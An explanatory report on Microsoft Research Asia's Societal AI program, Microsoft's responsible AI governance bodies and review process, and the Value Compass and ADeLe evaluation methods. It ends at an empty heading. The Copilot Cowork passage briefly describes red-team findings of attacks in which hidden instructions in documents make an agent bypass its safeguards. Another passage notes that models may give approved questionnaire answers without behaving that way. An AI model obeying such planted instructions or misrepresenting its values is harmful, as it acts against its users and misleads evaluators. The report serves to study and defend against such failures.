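# Microsoft Research Asia's Societal AI Program and Microsoft's Responsible AI Governance

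## What are Societal AI and Microsoft's responsible AI bodies?

Societal AI is a research program at Microsoft Research Asia. Its researchers work with psychologists, sociologists, lawyers and philosophers on the values of AI models, ways to evaluate the models, and their effects on society. Other bodies govern the AI that Microsoft builds and sells. The Office of Responsible AI sets and coordinates the company's internal rules, called the Responsible AI Standard, which product teams have to follow. An older group, the Aether committee, advises the Office and Microsoft's senior leaders.

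The Societal AI researchers and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI have very different powers. The researchers publish papers, hold lectures and build tests, while the Office runs a review that a high-risk product has to go through before release. The two groups share a lot of vocabulary, so a reader who sees "responsible AI" on a Microsoft Research page could easily mistake the researchers for the company's ethics department.

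Microsoft wrote nearly all of the public evidence about Societal AI and its own responsible AI bodies. A published rule is good evidence that the rule exists, but much weaker evidence that product teams follow it or that it has ever stopped anything.

### Societal AI and its people

Microsoft Research Asia dates from 1998 and has its major sites in Beijing and Shanghai, according to its job advertisement *Senior/Principal Researcher* (2026). The program's mission is to work with social scientists to study AI both as a technical tool and as something that has to fit into a society, according to Microsoft Research's *Societal AI* (2023), a project page that the lab last revised in June 2026.

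Three lines of research follow from it. The first is evaluation, which means finding out how a model will perform on tasks and in settings that nobody foresaw when writing the test. For this, the researchers borrow from psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological traits and abilities through tests. The second is value alignment, which means making a model's behavior fit human values. The project page refers to "diverse" values, so the researchers also have to ask whose values a model should fit, and their Value Compass project works on that problem. The third is safety, which aims to keep models reliable and controllable as they act with more autonomy. The page also lists directions the team is still exploring, such as human-AI collaboration and personalized AI.

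The program set out ten research questions in a 2025 white paper. The one arguably closest to governance is how regulation should evolve to govern AI development, which concerns regulation in general. None of the ten is about how Microsoft should govern its own products.

Much of the interdisciplinary work is academic research done with outside partners. Fang Luo, a psychologist at Beijing Normal University, and Luning Sun of the Psychometrics Centre at Cambridge share a project on assessing human and model capabilities together. Legal scholars at Renmin University of China have worked on getting language models to comply with the law, and two at Seoul National University have studied stereotypical bias. Tianguang Meng, a political scientist at Tsinghua University, has studied the effect of language models on occupations in China.

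It is unclear who leads the program now. The June 2026 page names no head. It lists six researchers, Jianxun Lian, Fangzhao Wu, Jing Yao, Xiaoyuan Yi, Haotian Li and Yang Ou, and gives a program manager, Beibei Shi, as the contact for collaborators. Xing Xie, who launched the work, is not on the list, but he was still at the lab that spring. His Microsoft Research staff page, as of April 2026, gives his title as Assistant Managing Director of the lab, and its Chinese text describes him as leading a team that covers data mining, social computing and responsible AI. A March 2026 podcast notice from Microsoft Research Asia introduces him as deputy head of the lab and lists him as discussing where an AI's values come from. Judging from these job titles, Xie most likely moved up and still oversees the work, while the six listed researchers carry it out.

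### From Aether to the Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft's responsible AI governance began with Aether, a committee of volunteer experts from within the company. The name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft Technical Fellow and research director, founded the committee with Brad Smith, the company's president, and has chaired it. The undated *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website gives 2016 as the founding year but calls 2017 the committee's first year. The two men probably set it up late in 2016 and it began work a few months later, though the page doesn't confirm this.

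Aether brought together people from research, engineering, law and policy in working groups that recommended policies and practices. Its most lasting product came from the working group on sensitive uses, which in 2017 proposed criteria for deciding when an AI application is risky enough to need a special review before deployment. Aether then built the review. The working group took new or difficult cases to the full committee. When existing practice didn't answer a question, the committee took it to Microsoft's senior leadership team, often with several options and their tradeoffs, and the senior leaders decided. According to Horvitz, such reviews led Microsoft to turn down some customer engagements and limit others.

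In 2019 Aether helped form the Office of Responsible AI, which took over its operational work, including the Sensitive Uses review. The Office's staff wrote the Responsible AI Standard, working closely with Aether's experts. The Office is responsible for the company's compliance with the Standard and also handles Microsoft's outside engagement on AI policy. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, leads the Office and signed the foreword of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) as Chief Responsible AI Officer.

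Aether kept the advisory role. According to Horvitz's website, the committee now concentrates on frontier topics and organizes "Laser studies", in which experts from several teams spend weeks or months on one emerging technology and report to senior leadership. In two of these studies, experts examined pre-release versions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's GPT-4, and advised the product teams months before general release, early enough to influence the products.

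It's unclear how active Aether is today. The main text of the 2026 report, some sixty pages on how Microsoft governs AI, doesn't mention the committee. It does describe Emerging Technologies, a program the Office launched in 2025. The program examines new capabilities, such as long-term memory and agents that operate a computer, and gives product teams early guidance where no formal policy exists yet. This sounds a lot like Aether's remaining job, so the Office may have absorbed more of the committee's work, as it absorbed the Sensitive Uses review in 2019. Microsoft hasn't said so, and it may have left the committee out of a public report simply because the committee advises in private.

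### How the Standard gets from a principle to a release

Microsoft's system starts with six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Principles like "fairness" are too general to check a product against, so Microsoft wrote the Standard to turn them into things a team can do. The first version dates from 2019. Microsoft updated it in 2022 and published the text. The company has since replaced the 2022 version, but that version shows most clearly how the principles lead to specific actions.

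The 2022 Standard broke the six principles into seventeen goals, each with requirements for the team building the system. One fairness goal, for example, was that a system should serve different demographic groups about equally well. To meet it, the team had to identify the groups at risk of getting worse service and test how the system performed for them. A speech recognition team would have to check the error rate for speakers with different accents as well as the average.

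One of the requirements, an impact assessment, applied to everyone. Early in development, the team used a template from the Office to describe what the system was for, who would use it, who else it might affect and what harm it could do. Reviewers had to approve the assessment, and the team had to update it as the system changed.

The assessment also helped to catch the cases that needed a closer look. Microsoft still uses essentially the criteria that Aether proposed in 2017. A use is sensitive if its foreseeable use or misuse could

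- have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that prioritizes access to healthcare;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a workplace safety alert might if it failed;
- restrict or undermine human rights, as computer vision in public spaces could restrict the right to assemble.

A use that meets any one of these criteria goes to the Sensitive Uses team in the Office. The reviewers study the case, compare it with earlier decisions and write guidance for the product team. Some uses fall into a stricter category, Restricted Uses. Under the current Standard, Microsoft may not deploy an outside supplier's application for a Restricted Use.

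The last step is the release decision, before which assessment teams check whether the product team has identified, measured and reduced the risks. Microsoft counts more than 1,900 submissions to the Sensitive Uses program since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. In the same twelve months, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for pre-release review.

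These large numbers show that the process is busy, but an outsider can't tell how strict it is because the report gives no count of products that reviewers refused, delayed or sent back for changes. The report also doesn't specify who makes the final decision when a product team and the Office disagree.

### The rebuilt Standard of 2026

By 2025, the Standard's old structure no longer fit many of Microsoft's products. Microsoft had written it for AI systems with a defined purpose, but a single assistant may now combine several models, some of them from other companies, with tools, stored memories and access to a user's files. To address this, Microsoft added generative AI requirements in 2023 and separate guidance on agents, memory and other new features in 2024 and 2025. Over the following year, it rebuilt the Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part. Microsoft doesn't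 name the teams, but says they covered research, engineering, policy, security and product development.

The new Standard sorts AI technology into three layers. The bottom layer is models, such as MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's own reasoning model. The middle layer is platform services, which developers use to build and run AI applications. The top layer is applications, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the company's office software. Agents don't have their own layer because agentic abilities can appear in any of the three.

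Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the post that announced the report, describes core requirements, which always apply, and scenario requirements, which apply only in particular cases, such as when a model has advanced cyber capabilities. Microsoft can change the scenario requirements without rewriting everything else. The first core requirement in each layer is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether any feature or use of it triggers scenario requirements. To do this, an employee answers a short set of factual questions about a planned release, and an internal system then assigns the matching requirements. Under both kinds of requirement, a team maps, measures and manages the risks, following three functions from a risk framework by the US standards agency NIST.

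One set of scenario requirements, the new Sensitive Interactions Policy, is close to the subject matter of Societal AI. It covers AI that holds open-ended conversations and remembers its users across sessions. The policy requires techniques to keep the system from behaving like a human, sets boundaries to help users avoid emotional entanglement, and calls for stronger safeguards for young people. It implies a view of how an AI should treat people, though Microsoft wrote it as a rule for products. Another set of requirements incorporates Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, a separate policy on models whose capabilities could threaten national security or public safety.

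The rebuilt Standard also has two chapters, divided by Microsoft's role. The Developer Chapter covers AI that the company makes. The new Deployer Chapter covers applications from other suppliers that Microsoft makes available to its employees or customers.

One example is Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks in a user's Microsoft 365 account, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. Microsoft says Cowork's agentic capabilities qualified it for a Sensitive Use review. The Sensitive Uses team and the company's AI Red Team, which attacks products to find weaknesses, identified the main risks as harmful content, unreliable results, and attacks in which a user or a hidden instruction in a document causes the agent to bypass its safeguards. The product team tested for these risks and added protections. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless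 the original instructions already gave permission, and it refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Microsoft offered it to a limited group in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but it gives no figures and doesn't say higher than what. It also doesn't explain in the report which of the three criteria for a sensitive use Cowork met. All three concern harm to people, and agentic capability isn't one of them. More than 30% of the year's Sensitive Use cases involved agents or autonomy, so either Microsoft reads the criteria broadly or the program now includes cases that the published wording doesn't quite cover.

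### Who answers to whom

The most senior governance body is the Responsible AI Council, which Brad Smith leads with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Its members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, and it holds quarterly oversight meetings. Below the Council, leaders in each division put policy changes into effect, and responsible AI champions in the product groups help with the daily work. Responsible AI leaders also regularly brief a committee of Microsoft's board of directors. The Council oversees the program that the Office runs, but Microsoft doesn't say whether Crampton or her Office reports to the Council or to someone else.

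Microsoft Research Asia is in a different part of the company. Its managing director, Lidong Zhou, is also a corporate vice president and the chief scientist of Microsoft's Asia-Pacific R&D Group. Eastmoney's *张祺任微软亚太研发集团主席* (2026) reported that Zhang Qi succeeded the retiring Wang Yongdong as the group's chairman in September 2026. Zhou's roles link the lab to the group, but the lab also belongs to Microsoft Research, so it may not report to the group's chairman, and it's uncertain whether the new appointment affects the Societal AI researchers. None of these documents names a manager whom the researchers share with the Office, or gives the researchers any say over whether a product ships.

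## What has Microsoft said about the links between them?

Microsoft has said little in public about how Societal AI relates to its responsible AI governance, and most of it is general. The researchers describe their work as part of the company's commitment to responsible AI, and they write that early research at the lab helped inform Microsoft's approach. But in the talks, articles and interview described below, they don't name a rule or a product review that their work changed. A named example would be much stronger evidence of a link than shared vocabulary, because researchers everywhere talk about fairness and transparency.

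### The workshop of October 2022

The earliest event the lab lists for the program is an online workshop on October 24, 2022, about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organizers called their subject "responsible AI" and didn't yet use the name Societal AI. According to Microsoft Research Asia's *Responsible AI Workshop* (2022), the organizers wanted sociologists to help study how AI could stratify society, and psychologists to explain why people need transparent models.

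In the slides for his keynote, *Responsible AI Research at Microsoft Research Asia*, Xing Xie presented Microsoft's AI principles near the start and then sorted the lab's work under three headings. The privacy section covered federated learning, which trains a shared model across many devices without collecting their raw data. The transparency section covered methods for explaining a model's behavior to people. The "ethics" section showed insults and stereotypes that the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 had produced, and a method for reducing both while a model generates text.

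Ethics isn't one of Microsoft's six principles. Xie explained the ethics heading as the need for AI to be "free from bias and hate". Bias falls under the fairness principle, but a model can be equally hateful to everyone, so the heading covers more than fairness. The researchers evidently used the company's principles where they fit and added their own category where they didn't, which a product team going through a review can't do.

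Societal AI also seems to have grown out of the work covered in the "ethics" part of the talk, which was the part of the lab's work that fit the company's principles least well. Xie ended that part of the talk with questions for other disciplines about "AI values", including how to keep AI aligned with human values as they change and how to predict an AI system's impact on society.

Five of the workshop's fourteen speakers came from Microsoft. All five, and all nine organizers, were from Microsoft Research Asia. The workshop page lists nobody as a member of the Office of Responsible AI or the Aether committee. One of the five speakers could have belonged to Aether, which recruited volunteers from research, but nobody spoke for either body. The workshop is therefore good evidence that the researchers knew Microsoft's principles and presented their work in those terms, but not that they worked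 with the people who apply them.

Two outside speakers discussed subjects close to the Office's work. Jonathan Zhu of City University of Hong Kong argued that people rarely ask how responsible AI products are once they are in use. He wanted evaluators to be fully independent of the staff responsible for the product, citing evidence-based medicine as the model. Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology argued that engineers shouldn't decide which values a system follows. Both arguments apply to Microsoft too, but neither abstract mentions how Microsoft handles these matters.

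### From "responsible AI" to "Societal AI"

Over the next seven months, the lab's workshops shifted from the properties of AI systems toward their effects on people. Microsoft Research Asia lists an event on the ethics of large models in February 2023, one on human cognition and education in April, and a closed-door one in May on subjects such as social equality and class mobility. By the end of 2023, the lab had a project page under the new name.

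The clearest explanation of the change is in Microsoft Research Asia's *Shaping the Future with Societal AI*, an undated article that invited young researchers to apply for the lab's 2024 visiting program. According to the article, Microsoft made "Responsible AI" a core principle years ago, and the rapid growth of AI has since made Societal AI "a forward-looking research direction". So the lab treated responsible AI as the company's settled commitment and Societal AI as research into what comes next. The article relates the two ideas rather than the organizations behind them. It also describes responsible AI loosely, as covering "privacy, security, fairness, and explainability", which leaves out inclusiveness and accountability, so it probably wasn't based on the Standard.

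The article cites Brad Smith's remark that a more powerful tool can do more good or more damage, and the program's project page also quotes him. Smith helped found Aether and now co-leads the Responsible AI Council, but these citations are weak evidence that he backs the program. The article took the remark from *Tools and Weapons*, a book he published in 2019, before the program had its name.

The older label, "responsible AI," stayed in use at the lab as the name of a research field. Fangzhao Wu and Jing Yao both listed it as a research interest in their biographies for a 2024 workshop, and Microsoft Research filed the program's 2025 white paper under "responsible AI" in its publications database.

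That 2024 workshop, held at the lab's advisory board meeting in Beijing in November, would have been a natural place for the Office to appear. Microsoft Research Asia's *2024 MSR Asia TAB Workshop* (2024) lists several talks on regulation. Sangchul Park of Seoul National University compared the rules for generative AI in the United States, China, the European Union and South Korea, and Hiroki Habuka of Kyoto University described Japan's approach. Two more legal scholars from Seoul, Stephan Sonnenberg and Yong Lim, presented a human rights framework that they hoped companies would use. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review also has a human rights criterion, so the Office could have contributed to that discussion.

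But the agenda lists no one from the Office or Aether. The Microsoft speakers from outside the lab were Doug Burger, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, and Jacki O'Neill, director of Microsoft Research Africa. Since 2022, the program had gained contacts within Microsoft, but only among other researchers.

The lab lists no event for 2025. Its next event, held online in May 2026, was about what an AI system should do when honesty conflicts with kindness.

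### The white paper and its claim of influence

In March 2025 the program published its white paper, *Societal AI: Research Challenges and Opportunities*, as a Microsoft technical report. Its named authors are Beibei Shi, Haotian Li and Xing Xie. In an accompanying statement, Lidong Zhou, the lab's head, said the team had worked with "leading social scientists" around the world toward AI that is responsible, inclusive and beneficial. He didn't mention Microsoft's product or policy teams.

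Microsoft Research's blog post presenting the paper contains the two most direct public statements about a link. The first is that the lab hosted the 2022 workshop "as part of Microsoft's commitment to responsible AI". This is plausible, since Xie had used the company's principles in his keynote, but it commits Microsoft to very little because almost any research on AI's risks could count as part of such a commitment.

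The second statement is much stronger. According to the post, Societal AI began nearly a decade ago with research on recommendation systems, the software that picks news or products for each user. The researchers found risks such as echo chambers, in which people keep seeing views like their own. The post says this led them to study privacy, fairness and transparency, "helping inform Microsoft's broader approach to responsible AI".

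If the claim is true, the lab influenced the company's governance from early on. The post doesn't support it with a policy, a date or the name of anyone who used the research. Microsoft drafted its AI principles in 2016 and adopted them in 2018, so research from about 2015 could have reached the people who wrote them. It would have had to reach them quickly to affect the first draft, so any influence seems more likely to have been on the later principles or the first Standard of 2019.

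Xie's 2022 slides suggest that the principles influenced the research instead. He presented a 2021 method for recommending news without collecting people's reading data under the heading of privacy, a principle Microsoft had adopted three years before. This doesn't refute the claim, which is about earlier work. A few conversations between researchers and the people who wrote the principles would also be enough to count as "helping inform" them. Some influence of that kind is plausible, but for now it rests only on Microsoft's assertion.

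Xie discussed the paper on *Abstracts*, a Microsoft Research podcast about new work. When the host called research on responsible AI a relatively new discipline, Xie answered that responsible AI had been evolving within Microsoft for about a decade, and that large language models had made its problems far more urgent. He didn't mention the Office, Aether or the Standard. He described in some detail how his team learned to work with social scientists through workshops, visits, joint projects and shared interns, but he described nothing similar with Microsoft's product teams. Asked who would benefit from the paper, he named AI researchers and social scientists first, then policymakers and "industry leaders", which could include Microsoft's own.

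### The ten questions and the six principles

The white paper sets out ten research questions. The table pairs each one with the closest of Microsoft's six principles, based on the wording of both.

| Research question | Closest principle |
|---|---|
| How to align AI with diverse human values and ethical principles | None |
| How to make AI fair and inclusive across cultures, regions and groups | Fairness; inclusiveness |
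| How to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable as it becomes more autonomous | Reliability and safety |
| How to improve collaboration between humans and AI | None |
| How to evaluate AI on new and unforeseen tasks | Reliability and safety, in part |
| How to make AI's decisions easier to interpret | Transparency |
| How AI will change human thinking, learning and creativity | None |
| How AI will change work and business | None |
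| How AI will change research in the social sciences | None |
| How regulation should evolve | Accountability, in part |

Three of the questions closely match four of the principles. The paper's diagram of research areas uses even closer names, including "AI fairness and inclusiveness", "AI safety and reliability" and "AI interpretability and transparency". The authors work at Microsoft and probably had its principles in mind, though these are standard terms in the field.

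Half of the questions have no counterpart. Three of those are about how AI will affect thinking, work and social science. A product team could hardly answer them before a release, because the effects depend on many products from many companies over years. The researchers' question about diverse values, which is how AI can fit people whose values differ, applies to Microsoft's principles themselves, because they are a fixed list of values for all its products.

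Two principles have no question of their own. One is accountability, which Microsoft Research lists in the blog post among the challenges that Societal AI studies. The closest of the ten questions is the general one about regulation. The other is privacy and security, a more surprising omission because privacy was the first of Xie's three headings in 2022. The lab hadn't dropped the subject, since Wu's 2024 biography lists privacy among his interests.

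Privacy also raises questions for social scientists. In 2022 Xie himself asked how the law should define private data and how to describe the degree of protection so that users can understand it. Perhaps the authors thought language models had made other problems more urgent. In any case, they clearly didn't build the agenda by going through the company's list item by item.

The white paper also has three principles of its own for bringing AI into society:

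- harmony, meaning that AI should minimize conflict and build trust so that people accept it;
- synergy, meaning that AI should complement human abilities and achieve things that neither people nor machines could alone;
- resilience, meaning that AI should stay robust and adapt as society and technology change.

Resilience overlaps with reliability and safety, but harmony and synergy have no equivalent among Microsoft's six principles. Those principles mostly describe qualities a system should have, whereas harmony and synergy describe a good relationship between AI and the people around it. Harmony is also debatable as a goal, because people sometimes have good reasons to reject a technology, and a system can win their acceptance without deserving it. Microsoft's accountability principle would help with that problem, but the white paper's three principles include nothing like it.

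### What Microsoft's governance reports credit

The researchers have mentioned Microsoft's approach to responsible AI, but Microsoft's main annual account of that approach for 2024 does not mention their work. The 67-page *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) does not refer to Societal AI, Value Compass or Microsoft Research Asia.

The report does devote several pages to research, and it credits other groups by name, among them the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC), a Microsoft Research team that works on measuring AI's risks. It also gives an example of research reaching the Office. Researchers studied the psychological risks of turning to chatbots for emotional support, and the Sensitive Uses team works closely with researchers on this subject when it writes early guidance for engineers. Microsoft also names a group of outside fellows who work on AI in the Global South and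 who commented on the Standard. No public statement about Societal AI is nearly this detailed.

The lack of a mention does not rule out a link. Microsoft counts Microsoft Research as a whole, which includes the Asia lab, among the teams that carry out "critical functions" in handling AI risks, along with Aether. The Office consults researchers, as well as engineers and lawyers, when it develops a policy, so a Societal AI finding could reach a rule through this regular consultation. The report also credits some work only to "Microsoft researchers", such as a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in the documents an AI reads. The lab may well have contributed to work like this without being named.

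The 2026 report overlaps more with Societal AI in subject matter. Microsoft bases its automated evaluations on STAC's research, and over the year it added outside benchmarks on topics such as AI companionship and the fair representation of people to its internal testing platform. Both topics would suit Societal AI, but Microsoft lists the benchmarks by topic and doesn't say in that passage who made them.

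The new Sensitive Interactions Policy is a similar case. Xie called AI "a social actor" in the 2025 podcast, and a year later Microsoft had a policy to stop its products from acting too much like people. The two are compatible, since Xie was describing AI's role in society and not recommending how a chatbot should behave. But the sequence doesn't show that one led to the other. Microsoft explains the policy by the growing number of people who turn to chatbots for personal advice and emotional support, a trend the Office could see in the company's own products.

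## How does measuring a model's values differ from checking a product against the Standard?

The Societal AI researchers measure a model's values to describe what it tends to favor and how that compares with what people in different places favor. Reviewers check a product against the Standard to decide whether it is safe enough to release to its likely users.

### From a theory of values to a score

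The researchers' main tool for measuring values is Value Compass. Its best-known component is psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that people everywhere hold ten basic values to different degrees: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition, conformity, benevolence and universalism. Self-direction, for example, means independent thought and action, while conformity means holding back impulses that would upset others or break social expectations.

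Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Compass Benchmarks*, scored 33 language models on Schwartz's ten values and on three other sets of dimensions:

- the five "moral foundations" of another psychological theory, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity;
- six dimensions specific to language models, such as competence in serving the user, which researchers found by applying to models the methods psychologists use to identify human traits;
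- six areas of safety, such as toxic content.

The four value systems have 27 dimensions in total. To measure a model's values, Yao and colleagues give it open-ended situations and score what it writes. They reject questionnaires written for people because a model can choose the answers people approve of without behaving that way. The score for a value is the average of F(x, y) over many situations x and the model's sampled answers y, where F is a "recognizer" that identifies which values an answer expresses.

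The situations come from another language model, which the researchers optimize to write useful test items. A useful item has to do two things. It has to bring out values at all, which a chemistry question wouldn't, and it has to bring out different values in different models. The generator therefore maximizes

(1 − α) × D + α × I

where D measures how far the models' values diverge on an item, I measures how strongly their answers express values, and α sets the balance between the two. The terms pull against each other, since models whose answers all expressed every value would look identical. When a developer releases or updates a model, the researchers can run the optimization again and get new items. This makes it harder for a model to score well because it saw the test during training.

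In the recognizer, a large language model first reduces an answer to a general idea, such as encouraging someone to succeed. A smaller model, which the researchers trained for the purpose, then matches the idea to a value, in this case achievement.

The researchers compare a model with a culture by calculating how closely the model's scores on Schwartz's values correlate with a country's scores, which they take from large social surveys, including the World Values Survey. Users can also choose the values they care about, the weight of each and the formula for combining the scores, then see which model fits best. A "Rawlsian" formula, for example, judges a model by its lowest score, so a high score on one value can't make up for a low score on another.

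### What the Value Compass results show

In one experiment, Yao and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B-Chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo on the five moral foundations. Both models scored implausibly high on questionnaires and moral judgment questions, but much lower when they had to respond to situations. The researchers conclude that the older tests measure knowledge of values rather than conduct. This is a reasonable reading, but the scores could also have dropped because the new test is harder, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the new test is more accurate.

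Another experiment compared a fixed set of questions with the generated items on four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. All four scored nearly the same on the fixed questions, but their scores on the generated items clearly differed. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had optimized the generator to find items on which models differ. The models did answer those items differently, but it's hard to infer from this how much they differ in ordinary conversations.

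The paper illustrates such a difference with a question about teaching methods. The answer from o3-mini, which had scored higher on self-direction and stimulation, favored learning through experience because it encourages creativity. The answer from DeepSeek-R1, which leaned toward conformity, favored standardized instruction. The example makes the scores easier to understand, but it's only one example. The team also asked 15 people to try the platform. They rated it useful and easy to use, but their ratings don't show whether the scores are right.

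The platform also ranks models, by default on their average score across all the dimensions in a value system. This makes sense for safety but is odd for Schwartz's values, since a model would move up the ranking by expressing more desire for power, and a high score on conformity would make up for a low one on self-direction. The separate scores are much more informative than the rank.

### ADeLe and the measurement of abilities

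The program also measures what models can do. Its strongest result in this area is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method for predicting whether a model will succeed at a task it hasn't tried. Microsoft's researchers worked on it with academics at other institutions. Cambridge Judge Business School says the University of Cambridge led the study, and the senior author, José Hernández-Orallo of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, also has a project on the Societal AI page.

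Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, rated test questions on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty (how unusual a question is and how long it takes). For example, a classic psychology puzzle asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. It might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

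GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample, and their agreed ratings matched GPT-4o's well. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time, so ability and difficulty are in the same units.

Next, for each model, the researchers trained a simple statistical predictor on the ratings, along with a measure of how easy each question is to guess. They judged it by a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Averaged over the models, with more weight on the better ones, the results were:

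| What the predictor had to handle | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of its training | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 |

On the left-out tasks, a predictor that used the questions' full text and much more compute reached 0.79. So the 18 scales capture something general about difficulty, though the predictions get worse as the material becomes less familiar.

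Microsoft Research's *ADeLe*, a blog post of April 2026, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which was measured on familiar tasks and isn't the share of correct predictions. On held-out tasks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.852, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues.

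Researchers can also use ADeLe to check construct validity, which is how well a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues required a benchmark to have a good range of difficulty on the abilities it claims to test and to require little of any other ability. None of the 20 benchmarks met both requirements. One benchmark's makers presented its civil service exam questions as a test of logical reasoning, but the questions differed mainly in how much knowledge of applied and social science they required. Such differences between benchmarks help explain why one small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on another.

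The models in the study are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that they had few good questions at the top of the scales. They also didn't measure values, but they invite others to add scales that do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ADeLe questions to study what a model tends to do (its "propensities") as well as what it can do.

### An invented example: advice on family disputes

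Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that advises people in two countries on family disputes. A typical user might be a woman whose father wants her to give up a job in another city and come home to run the family shop. The example is invented, including the scores below, which cover five of Schwartz's ten values and run from 0 to 10.

| Value | Chatbot | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
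| Benevolence | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Self-direction | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Tradition | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Conformity | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Power | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The chatbot's scores correlate at 0.99 with country A's and 0.65 with country B's. The 0.65 comes from benevolence and power, where all three columns have similar scores. The correlation with country B is −0.99 on self-direction, tradition and conformity, the values the woman and her father are arguing about.

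Real comparisons could have the same problem. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a study of the morals that people and models draw from stories, notes that people across cultures usually rank benevolence highest and power lowest. A model's values could therefore correlate moderately well with those of almost any country. The separate scores would show that the chatbot is likely to tell the woman to keep her job, and that many people in country B would find this advice one-sided.

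An impact assessment would start from the product. The team would have to describe who will use the chatbot and who else it could affect, such as the father or the children in a custody dispute, and consider what happens when a user describes violence at home. Advice on divorce or custody could affect someone's legal status, and bad advice to a victim of violence could lead to injury, so the chatbot would probably count as a sensitive use. If it remembered users between conversations, the rules on emotional entanglement would apply too. Reviewers might then allow a release on condition that the chatbot refers dangerous cases to local services and the team tests it in both countries' languages.

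The value profile would miss almost all of this. It describes the model's tendencies and contains nothing about custody law, how private conversations are stored or a shelter's phone number. An ability test like ADeLe could fill part of the gap, for example by predicting that the model will often fail at harder legal questions.

The impact assessment could easily miss the chatbot's preference for independence. Each answer might be polite, accurate and safe, and the preference would only show up across hundreds of them. A reviewer could catch it under the fairness principle, because the product would serve one country better than the other, but only if someone thought to look at values.

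Neither method determines what the chatbot should do about the difference. The woman asking for advice may not share country B's average values, and she may be asking because she disagrees with her family, so matching that average would not necessarily be respectful. Someone has to make an ethical choice about whether a chatbot should follow her values, her country's or neither before a profile can count for or against a release.

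### Do tests of human values work on language models?

Psychologists can treat a person's answers to a values test as a sign of something lasting because most people answer in much the same way when they retake it. A language model may change its answer when someone rewords the question, reorders the options or gives the model a role to play. If the answers depend that much on wording, the score may not measure anything stable in the model, and the test lacks construct validity. Researchers are still working on this problem, and *VALCON* (2026), for example, is a benchmark of how consistent a model's values stay when roles change.

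The Value Compass team replies that the fault lies mostly with questionnaires. Yao and colleagues score conduct in many different situations and average the results, so one oddly worded item has little effect on the total. Averaging works well if the shifts are random, but badly if a model's values depend on the situation. A chatbot that favored tradition with older users and independence with younger ones would get middling scores on both values, which wouldn't describe its behavior with either group. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly criticizes Yao's work on Schwartz's values for reducing each model to a single set of scores and losing the variation behind them.

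A direct test would be to reword the same items and see whether the scores change. The main-text experiments in the Value Compass paper compare types of test and sets of items, but don't reword items in this way.

The comparison with cultures has a further weakness. The team rejects questionnaires for models, yet the platform compares what a model writes with countries' scores from surveys in which people answer questions about their own values. This difference could matter a lot, because in *Lessons Without Borders?*, the morals that models wrote expressed Schwartz's values more often than the morals that people wrote, whichever model did the rating. A model might therefore get high scores partly because language models tend to moralize.

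Using language models to do the scoring also carries a risk. Microsoft reports that researchers at its Sociotechnical Alignment Center found significant validity gaps in evaluations where one AI system judges another. That finding concerns such evaluations in general, and Value Compass's two-part recognizer may do better than most. Still, the scores are more convincing for comparing models that answered the same items than for measuring how closely a model shares a country's values.

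### Does passing a review show good behavior?

Compliance reviews also have a validity problem. A team can complete every step and still release a harmful product, because reviewers can only check the risks that someone thought of, using the tests that someone chose. A completed review is evidence that the team followed a process, but it doesn't establish how well the product behaves.

Microsoft acknowledges part of this in its 2026 report, which describes evaluations of individual models and "static assessments" as less effective for products that combine several models and tools. The report also describes validity gaps in common red-teaming measures. A low rate of successful attacks may simply mean that the testers tried the wrong attacks.

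Microsoft mainly responds by bringing in more testers and continuing to check products after release. In the year to mid-2026 it worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe ones such as biological and cyber weapons. In 2025 it also wrote response plans for 13 kinds of incident. These measures are sensible, and outside testers may well notice what a product team overlooked. But monitoring after release catches a problem only once some users have run into it. It also works best for failures that people report, and the woman in the example would have little reason to report polite advice that happened to favor independence.

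### Where the two kinds of work overlap

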